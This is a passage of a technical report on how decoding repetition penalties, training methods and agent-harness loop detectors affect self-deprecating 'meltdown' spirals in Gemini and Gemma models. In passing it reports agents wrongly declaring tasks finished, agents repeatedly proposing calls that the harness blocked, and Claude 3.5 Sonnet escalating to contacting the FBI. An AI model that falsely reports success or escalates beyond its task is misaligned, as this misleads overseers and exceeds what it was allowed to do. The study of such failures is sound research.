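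A substitution experiment would settle whether the emotional content matters in the verbatim stage. Researchers could take a Gemma 3 session in which the model has begun repeating a self-insult and replace the insult with a neutral sentence of the same length and initial probability, such as a remark about a line number. They would then measure how likely the model is to repeat the sentence again and, when it leaves the loop, how often it goes back to the puzzle. Anyone who thinks the emotional content is incidental should expect no difference on either measure. If the neutral loop lasts just as long but the model returns to work more often after it, the emotional content affects whether the model recovers but doesn't keep the loop going.

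## Whether repetition penalties would stop the spirals

The remedy claim is that suppressing repetition would end a meltdown spiral. The usual tool is a repetition penalty. Anyone who controls the decoder can switch one on without retraining the model. Some penalties would almost certainly have cut the July loop short. It is much less clear that Gemini would then have gone back to the compiler, because a penalty only lowers the scores of certain tokens, and the model still has to write something.

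### How the penalties work

In most open-source software, "repetition penalty" means a rule that Keskar and colleagues introduced in *CTRL* (2019). It divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a number $\theta$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\bigl(u_i/(T\theta_i)\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(u_j/(T\theta_j)\bigr)}$$

where $\theta_i$ equals $\theta$ for used tokens and 1 for all others. Keskar and colleagues recommended greedy decoding with a $\theta$ of about 1.2, which lowers a score of 12 to 10.

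Scores can also be negative. Dividing −12 by 1.2 gives −10, which makes the token more likely, so most software now multiplies negative scores by $\theta$ instead. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that the penalty still depends on where the zero point of a model's scores lies. That zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, if $\theta$ is 1.3 and a used token scores 20 against an unused token's 19, the penalty lowers the used token's score by 4.6 points. If the scores are 10 and 9, it lowers it by 2.3, and if they are 0 and −1, it doesn't lower it at all. The same $\theta$ can therefore penalize repetition heavily in one model and lightly in another.

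OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes two penalties that subtract instead of dividing:

$$u'_i = u_i - \alpha_f\, c_i - \alpha_p\,[c_i > 0]$$

$c_i$ is the number of times the model has already written token $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ grows with every use, while the presence penalty $\alpha_p$ is the same after one use as after a hundred. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably lower the quality of the text.

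Other rules apply to sequences instead of single tokens. A ban on repeated n-grams sets $u'_i$ to minus infinity if token $i$ would complete a run of $n$ tokens that the text already contains. With $n = 4$, the model can write "I am a disgrace" only once.

DRY, which Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe and test, is a more gradual version of the same idea. For each candidate token, it looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text and that the candidate came straight after. If the longest such match has $m_i$ tokens, and $m_i$ is at least $a$, the new score is

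$$u'_i = u_i - \lambda\, b^{\,m_i - a}$$

In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, the defaults are $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$. The penalty is then 1.4 points for a match of three tokens and 70 points for a match of ten. Matches can't extend across "sequence breakers" such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so DRY mostly doesn't penalize repeated formatting.

### Fourteen uses of "disgrace"

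Suppose that after "I am a", a looping model gives "disgrace" a probability of 0.998 and the next most likely token a probability of 0.001. The gap between their scores is $\ln(0.998/0.001)$, or about 6.9. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the score of "disgrace" by 6.5 after 13 uses and by 7 after 14, so after the 14th use the other token becomes more likely, if the model hasn't used it yet. The table compares the penalties at common settings.

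| Penalty | Setting | Points taken off "disgrace" | Overturns a lead of 6.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CTRL* | $\theta = 1.2$ | 4.2, if its score is 25 | No |
| Presence | 1 | 1 | No |
| Frequency | 0.5 | 0.5 per use | After 14 uses |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | $n = 4$ | All | At the first repeat |
| DRY | llama.cpp defaults | $0.8 \times 1.75^{m-2}$ | Once the match reaches six tokens |

(A score of 25 is about the median for the top token in one of the coding models that Hollows measured.)

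These results are for greedy decoding. Sampling can leave the loop sooner, because after ten uses the frequency penalty has lowered the probability of "disgrace" from 99.8 to 77 percent, if none of the alternatives has been used.

Before the verbatim loop began, Gemini had written fourteen sentences that started "I am a disgrace to". A frequency penalty of 0.5 would therefore have lowered the score of "disgrace" by 7 points before Gemini first wrote "I am a disgrace." as a whole sentence, and the loop might never have formed. But the word's lead over other tokens could have been much larger than 6.9 points. In the most extreme case Chen and Wang measured, it could take up to 76 copies at this penalty before top-p sampling allowed any other token.

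The penalty also has to count the whole history. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, which hold 12 full copies of a five-token sentence. The penalty on "disgrace" then stops growing at 6 points, and greedy decoding never leaves the loop. Chen and Wang found the same weakness in their pasting experiments with top-p sampling. In ten of their eleven models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens left 56 to 99 percent of texts locked, and a presence penalty of 1 left 77 to 100 percent locked. When the frequency penalty counted the full history, no text stayed locked.

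Whether DRY would have stopped the loop depends on how Gemini's repeated sentences were laid out. If they ran on in one paragraph, DRY would have overcome a lead of 6.9 points at the second word of the third copy. If each sentence was on its own line, the match would have restarted at every line break, and the penalty could never have exceeded about 2.5 points. Chen and Wang tested this effect by inserting colons, which also restart the match, into repeated text. With six tokens between colons, 61 percent of the texts kept repeating under DRY, compared with 0.2 percent with eight tokens.

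They closed this gap with a second penalty, which counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens and ignores breakers. It triples with each further recurrence, so it would have overturned a lead of 6.9 within about ten copies of Gemini's sentence. In 1,800 tables, logs and similar outputs from five models, 319 loops ran to the length limit at the developers' settings. DRY reduced that to 150, and the two together reduced it to zero.

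### What the model writes instead

When a repetition penalty stops the model repeating a token, the decoder picks another token, which may be no better. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which QwQ-32B worked on a competition mathematics problem with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3. The model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then chose a new token and repeated that.

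In the July loop, every token of the sentence would have collected penalties, and the loop would have broken wherever the repeated token had the smallest lead over the alternatives. If that was after "I am a", the likely replacement would have been another description of Gemini. "Failure" is an obvious candidate, since Gemini had called itself one just before the list. If the loop broke at the start of a sentence, almost anything could have followed, including a remark about the compiler.

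However, suppose that in a long coding session Gemini had already written "compiler" 60 times and "embarrassment" never. A frequency penalty of 0.5 would lower the score of "compiler" by 30 points and leave "embarrassment" unchanged. A penalty that counts the full history is good at breaking loops, but it also discourages the task's vocabulary more than an insult the model hasn't used yet. Ginart and colleagues attribute the failures they saw to a similar effect. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and the penalty eventually suppresses common words they need.

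Synonyms can also prolong the self-abuse. If the model had twenty equally likely insulting nouns for itself, and the first word of a useful remark trailed each of them by 6.9 points, then under greedy decoding with a frequency penalty of 0.5 it would use each noun about 14 times, or 280 insults in total, before it made the remark. The words "I am a" would lose points too, so the model would probably have changed how it began its sentences by then, perhaps to "My work is" or "You trusted".

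### Where repetition is correct

Code has to repeat itself. Brackets must close, variable names must stay the same, and each line of a block needs the same indentation. Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter coding model fill in 200 real templates for JSON, a common data format. Without a penalty, 97 percent of the outputs were valid, but with the *CTRL* penalty at 1.3, only 23 percent were. This happens because the penalty can push the right token below a wrong one. If the right bracket has a score of 20, the penalty subtracts 4.6 points, which is enough to put it behind the runner-up even if their probabilities were 99 percent and 1 percent.

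A milder setting of 1.1, a default in one popular program, did less damage to the JSON, 95.5 percent of which was valid. But the model still solved fewer problems from a standard programming set, 47 percent, down from 59 percent.

Lazaridis and colleagues set the repetition penalty to 1.3 in a small Gemma 4 model and asked for a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the length limit while its syntax got steadily worse. In one case, the model had used `writeln!` so often that it wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty also garbled refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A setting of 1.15 left the code intact, and the largest Gemma 4 model wrote sound Rust even at 1.3.

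Repetition penalties also discourage necessary repetition. A story has to reuse its characters' names, and a calculation has to carry the same numbers from line to line. Weidmann and colleagues found that a ban on repeated n-grams lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on both general-knowledge questions and grade-school mathematics.

DRY had no measurable effect on that model's accuracy. But when Chen and Wang tested smaller models on grade-school and harder mathematics, DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They attribute the loss to DRY penalising matches of only a few tokens, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Replacing DRY with their counting penalty restored accuracy, and one of 1,800 outputs looped until it reached the limit. When a user asked for exact repetition, DRY made the models fail about 90 percent of the time, with or without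 the counting penalty.

Ginart and colleagues' penalty, based on a method for compressing files, depends on how long a match with earlier text is and how far back it lies. It ignores text beyond the last 512 tokens, so sixty uses of "compiler" from before that point would not add to the penalty. On mathematics and science questions, it almost eliminated loops in two reasoning models under greedy decoding without lowering their scores. The best settings of the *CTRL* penalty still left up to about 4 percent of outputs looping at low temperatures.

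For a coding agent, a badly chosen penalty could even make meltdowns more likely, because broken code fails more tests.

### Remedies beyond the decoder

Training can reduce loops without penalising the code a model writes afterwards. DITTO did this by teaching a model to make each copy of a sentence less likely. Antidoom, a newer method that Liquid AI published in July 2026, targets the token at which a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports the company's own tests of the method.

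Liquid AI collects training examples by giving the model difficult prompts at a low temperature and looking for passages that repeat at least four times. At the first token of the first repeat, training lowers the score of the token the model chose and raises the scores of up to 20 plausible alternatives, while barely changing the scores of all other tokens. In one of the company's models, the most common tokens at the start of a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". Liquid AI limits how often each appears in the training data, because suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

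On reasoning-heavy prompts, the share of looping outputs from Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9 to 1 percent under greedy decoding. In an early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B, it fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. Benchmark scores also rose, and the company credits the gain entirely to the reduction in loops.

Before the training, the models looped less and scored better as the temperature rose, although many outputs still looped at 0.67. After it, with most of the loops gone, they did best near greedy decoding and got worse towards a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures had apparently helped mainly by reducing loops.

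The first round of training also exposed new loops that started at other tokens, and a second round reduced them. Similarly, when a frequency penalty stops a model from repeating one token, the model can start repeating another. Training for too long also created new loops.

Liquid AI had earlier reduced loops as part of ordinary post-training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the share of looping outputs after each stage:

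| Stage of training | Looping outputs |
|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For preference training, the company generated six answers to each prompt. If any looped, it used a looping answer as the bad example, even if a judge model had scored another answer lower. Early in reinforcement learning, it subtracted reward for repeated n-grams. The company didn't publish a version without that penalty, so the last drop may partly come from the model getting better at solving the problems.

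Another approach is to stop the model from attending to the repeated text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the output for three signs of a loop: few different words, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens chosen with high confidence. When at least two signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated passages from the KV cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and some of the recent text that wasn't repeating.

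The test used two models, with 1.7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and prompts designed to cause loops. With a full cache, 93.5 to 100 percent of outputs looped. With LoopGuard, between 1.3 and 2.7 percent did, and the models also did slightly better on questions about long documents. But the test identified loops partly by the same word-variety and compression thresholds that trigger LoopGuard, which may make the result look better than it is. LoopGuard also intervened nearly five times per output on average, so deleting the repeated text ended individual loops, but the models kept starting new ones.

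### Four kinds of spiral

**Verbatim repetition.** A full-history frequency penalty, an n-gram ban or Chen and Wang's counting penalty should each end a loop like the 86 copies of "I am a disgrace," but a presence penalty or a mild *CTRL* penalty might not. Antidoom's loop detector would also catch it, since four copies of the sentence exceed its 60-character minimum. The claim that repetition penalties would stop the spirals is therefore right for this part of the July session, but only about the loop itself.

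A repetition penalty would probably not stop a model that keeps blaming itself in different words. DRY and n-gram bans look for repeated sequences and would find almost none, while a frequency penalty favours insults the model has used least. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may also miss repetition in varied words. Reworded self-corrections persisted in the larger Gemma 4 models after Lazaridis and colleagues edited them. Preference training on tone, which nearly eliminated Gemma 3's distress, is a better candidate for stopping these spirals.

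Claude 3.5 Sonnet's escalation from closing its business to contacting the FBI gives a penalty even less repeated text to act on. Penalising used words could make matters worse by favouring new accusations and appeals to higher authorities. The list of disgraces is an intermediate case. A strong penalty would break up the repeated phrase "I am a disgrace to", but it would also make the model more likely to end the phrase with something new.

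Decoding penalties are a poor way to stop an agent from repeating actions. Tool calls are often in JSON, where colons and quotation marks interrupt DRY's matches and the *CTRL* penalty causes syntax errors. In the DeLoop experiments, an agent looped slightly more often with a repetition penalty than without one. Gumaan argues that a clearer error message won't help if an agent is copying a failed call. He recommends that the harness either remove the call's text from the context or make that exact call impossible to generate. But removing the text can make the agent forget that it tried the call, and blocking calls from running did not stop an agent from proposing them.

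### Testing a penalty on distress

No published study seems to have applied a repetition penalty to distress spirals. In the closest experiment, from *Gemma Needs Help*, hiding Gemma 3's earlier replies greatly reduced its distress. That is a much stronger intervention than a repetition penalty, which leaves the earlier replies in view and only makes the model less likely to reuse their exact words.

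Gemma 3 is an open model, so outside researchers could run the missing experiment with the same impossible puzzles. They would compare decoding with no penalty, a full-history frequency penalty, Chen and Wang's counting penalty, and a placebo. Weidmann and colleagues used a placebo that changed scores as often as DRY did but ignored whether the text was repeating, and it barely reduced repetition. In this experiment, the placebo would show whether any disturbance of the scores reduces the spirals.

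The penalties should exempt digits and arithmetic signs, because a puzzle about 4, 6, 25 and 100 requires the model to reuse those numbers in every attempt. Researchers should reduce each run of identical text to a single copy before the judge sees it, because repetition counts as distress on the frustration scale. They should also include solvable puzzles, to see whether the model returns to the task or merely becomes less repetitive.

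The penalty should start at different points in different conversations. Researchers would switch it on from the first turn to test whether repetition helps start the distress, and after the first self-insult to test whether repetition sustains it. To test the verbatim stage, they would switch it on once the model had written the same sentence three times. About 80 conversations per condition would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the share of distressed responses from 80 percent, about the level in the original experiment, to 60 percent.

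If the degeneration account is right, distress should fall along with repetition, and by much more than it does under the placebo. If the loops disappear but the model keeps insulting itself in new words, suppressing repetition has only varied the wording of the spiral without stopping it.

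## Loop detection in agent software

Unlike a repetition penalty, a harness can stop a run, add a message or remove part of the history. But it has to recognise the loop first, and the usual methods are much better at spotting repeated actions than repeated expressions of despair.

### Step limits and missing limits

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 as an example. A cap works without recognising repetition, but it acts late. A cap of 50 might well not have stopped the twenty or so gloomy attempts in the July session.

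Developers also leave caps out, or put them in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for paths on which an agent could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Some projects had a limit that didn't cover the whole loop. If an agent is limited to ten turns but an outer program can restart it indefinitely, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

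That is less than 1 percent of the projects, but the scanner finds only loops that are visible in the code's structure. The researchers also didn't measure how often these loops run in practice.

One confirmed case, in an NVIDIA sample assistant, resembles the experiments that provoked distress in Gemma 3. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the user message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. After twenty empty replies, the context ends with twenty copies of this rebuke. This might provoke distress language, though nobody has reported that it does.

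### Counting identical steps

Most detectors look for repeated tool calls. They use a hash, a short code computed from the call and its arguments, so that identical calls get identical codes. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, the agent is looping at step $t$ if

$$h(a_i) = h(a_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j \le t \text{ with } j - i \le W$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $h$ is the hash and $W$ is the size of the window. This rule would flag an agent for running the same test twice, so working harnesses usually wait for more repeats.

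| Software | What has to repeat | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| OpenHands | The same action, ending in an error | 3 times |
| A terminal coding agent | The same call with the same arguments | 3 times |
| Crush | The same tool interaction | More than 5 of the last 10 steps |
| Gemini CLI | The same call, consecutively | 5 times |

The third row comes from *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). The developers added the check because their step limits were too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a nonexistent file. The figures for Crush, another coding agent, are in its source file *loop_detection.go*.

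According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the open-source coding agent also flags two steps that alternate for six cycles, three messages in a row without user input, and repeated errors about context window size. The detector is on by default and can halt the agent.

When OpenHands compares two actions, it includes the thought the agent wrote with each one. It may therefore miss an agent that reruns the same failing command but expresses despair in new words each time. If the agent reruns the command without comment, OpenHands detects the loop by the fourth attempt. The message rule counts whole messages, so a single message that repeats "I am a disgrace" 86 times would not trigger it.

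### Gemini CLI and the summer of 2025

Google added loop detection to Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, at about the time of the meltdown reports. The release notes for version 0.1.14, which NewReleases reproduces, list a simple loop detector, a check by a language model, a detector based on hashing, and a fix for a fault that had reset the loop counts on every other event. The notes are undated, but the number of a later version, in NewReleases' *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.1.16-nightly.250804.a8984a9b*, contains the date 4 August 2025, so version 0.1.14 probably came out before Kilpatrick's reply about the "infinite looping bug" on 7 August. It could not have helped in the July session, which ran in Cursor.

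Unlike OpenHands, Gemini CLI also looks for repetition within a message. According to comments in its code (Google, 2025), the detector cuts the text into overlapping chunks of a fixed size and hashes each one. It reports a loop if the same chunk appears often enough and the repeats are on average no more than five chunk lengths apart. It ignores code blocks, where repetition is normal.

Suppose chunks are 50 characters long and ten appearances trigger the detector. "I am a disgrace." takes up 17 characters with the space after it, so the same chunk recurs every 17 characters. The tenth appearance ends 203 characters into the loop, during the twelfth copy, and the detector would have prevented the other 74. The list before the loop probably wouldn't have triggered the detector, because the repeated part, "I am a disgrace to", is too short to fill a chunk and the rest of each sentence kept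 changing.

The despondent comments earlier in the session would also have gone undetected, since they shared so little wording. Only the third method might have caught them. In that method, Gemini CLI periodically has a language model check whether the conversation is looping.

Detectors also interrupt good work. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user reports that Cursor, which evidently now has its own detector, stopped an explanation of internet addresses because the binary digits included long runs of zeros. According to the *Gemini CLI Changelog* (2025), Google gave users a way around this problem in September 2025 by adding a dialog that lets them turn detection off for the session when it finds a loop.

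According to the same changelog, Gemini CLI had a workaround until 1 September 2025 that encouraged it to continue conversations on the user's behalf. Google removed the workaround as a fix for the "model talking to itself". This part of the harness may have caused loops by keeping the model writing after it had finished. Google was still working on loops the following summer, when its *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) listed a mitigation for infinite loops.

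### CANDID's second opinion

Counting repeated steps can show that an agent is repeating itself, but not whether it is making progress, so some harnesses use a model to judge progress. The agent's own judgment may be biased, so the system in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) runs its evaluator as a separate process that checks external evidence directly.

*CANDID*, which controls small models that operate a computer screen, combines counting with a model's judgment:

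1. A rule compares the agent's proposed action with its last five. It flags a third click near the same spot, for example, or a repeating cycle of two to four actions.
2. The agent's own model looks at the screen and the recent history and decides whether the agent is stuck. It doesn't see the rule's evidence, which could bias its answer.
3. If the model confirms the loop, it proposes four new actions at a temperature of 1. The harness discards any that match the blocked action, along with any claim that the task is finished.
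4. The model chooses from the remaining actions. If none remain, the original action goes ahead.

On 361 desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps, this raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.8 to 34.8 percent. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 35.3 to 38.8 percent, but it also had a safeguard against declaring a task finished too early. A written warning without blocking brought the larger model to 37.0 percent. After such a warning, that model repeated exactly the same action 61.5 percent of the time.

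The four proposals were all identical in only 8 percent of the loops and all different in 48 percent, so the model could usually produce another action. The alternatives were mostly of the same type, though, such as a click somewhere else. A more sensitive setting, which flagged the second similar action instead of the third, removed nearly all of the smaller model's gain, probably by interrupting useful repetition.

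Loop recovery alone made loops much rarer in the larger model, but it partly replaced them with another failure, as more runs then ended with the agent wrongly declaring success.

### What the model reads next

After a harness detects a loop, its response determines what text the model continues from. Halting leaves the history unchanged, so if the user later resumes the session, the model continues from text that still contains the whole spiral.

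A warning leaves the history in place and adds a message that the agent is stuck. Gemini CLI starts with a warning. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of an agent that copies Google's design, describes a message telling the model to take a step back, followed by a hard stop if the loop continues. The same file notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection. *AgentTether* (2026) spaces out its interventions and avoids sending the same reminder twice. That seems wise, because a harness that warns at every repeat adds more repetition to the history.

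Telling a model that its earlier work was wrong doesn't cancel the influence of that work. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models solved number puzzles with a wrong draft in their context. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without one, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they did without a draft.

Blocking a call also leaves the history intact and usually adds an error message. The model may still keep trying, as Chen and colleagues found when their agent kept proposing calls that the harness refused to run. OpenRouter, whose software lets developers choose how to respond to a loop, explains that a harness can't block repeated text because the text has already appeared. If a model keeps repeating a sentence like "I am a disgrace", the harness can only stop the run or steer the model away.

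Rolling back the history removes material that the model might copy, but it may not undo a coding agent's changes to files. *Gemini CLI*'s rewind command, added in early 2026, lets users go back through the session history. If only the history goes back, the agent is left with broken code and no record of having broken it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states this result in its title. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids the mismatch by recording and restoring both the context and the state of the environment.

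Starting a fresh context removes even more, and it is the standard advice on user forums. The reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeats itself forever* recommends starting a new chat as often as possible. A reply to Maqwr, in *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover*, suggests a new conversation when the agent is stuck in a "corrupted context loop". A new conversation should end a loop that depends on copying, but it may inherit a summary of the old one, and the task is no easier than before. OpenClaw, another agent, has a separate guard for loops that continue after the harness compacts the history, so clearing out old text evidently doesn't always stop them.

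None of these systems' developers report measuring distress language. The table's measurements come from conversations in which researchers rejected Gemma 3's answers to puzzles, and its last column applies those measurements to harnesses.

| Response | Measured in Gemma 3 | Inferred for a spiralling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nothing | Distress language stops appearing, but may resume with the session |
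| Warning | Frustration rose with repeated rejections and stayed low after "Continue" or "Okay" | A warning that reports failure makes distress worse, while a neutral one may not |
| Block | Nothing | Much like a warning, because the model receives an error |
| Roll back | Hiding the model's earlier replies greatly reduced frustration; rewriting them calmly delayed its return by five to seven turns | Distress falls, then returns if the task keeps failing |
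| Fresh context | Frustration was low at the start of a conversation | Distress starts low and rises again with new failures |

The wording of a warning could therefore matter as much as its timing. "You have failed five times" resembles a rejection. A more neutral message, which a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reproduced in *Antigravity is down again*, begins "Your output is flagged for looping content" and includes instructions for continuing if the repetition was intentional. Researchers could easily compare the two using an open model that spirals, by inserting one or the other after the same failed attempt and scoring the model's next comment.

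### Fewer reports after a fix

A detector that halts looping output can reduce reports of spirals without reducing the number of spirals. Suppose that 100 sessions spiral in a month and 10 of them end in a long verbatim loop. Users post half of the looping sessions and 2 percent of the others, or about seven in total. If a detector then cuts every loop short, and users post those sessions at the same 2 percent rate as the others, reports fall to two a month, although 100 sessions still spiral.

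Fewer screenshots of spirals after Google's updates in the summer of 2025 would not confirm the degeneration account, even if every update had targeted looping. Stopping the loops would reduce screenshots whether repetition had caused the spirals or had only given them a memorable ending. Screenshots would also become less common if Google had trained Gemini to use a calmer tone.

The text from before the detector steps in is more informative. Version 0.1.14 of Gemini CLI began logging the type of each loop it detected and the prompt that led to it, so Google may be able to find the affected sessions. If an update only cuts loops short, first self-insults should be as common after it as before. If an update makes the model less prone to repetition without changing its tone, and first self-insults become rarer, that would be evidence that repetition helps start the spirals.
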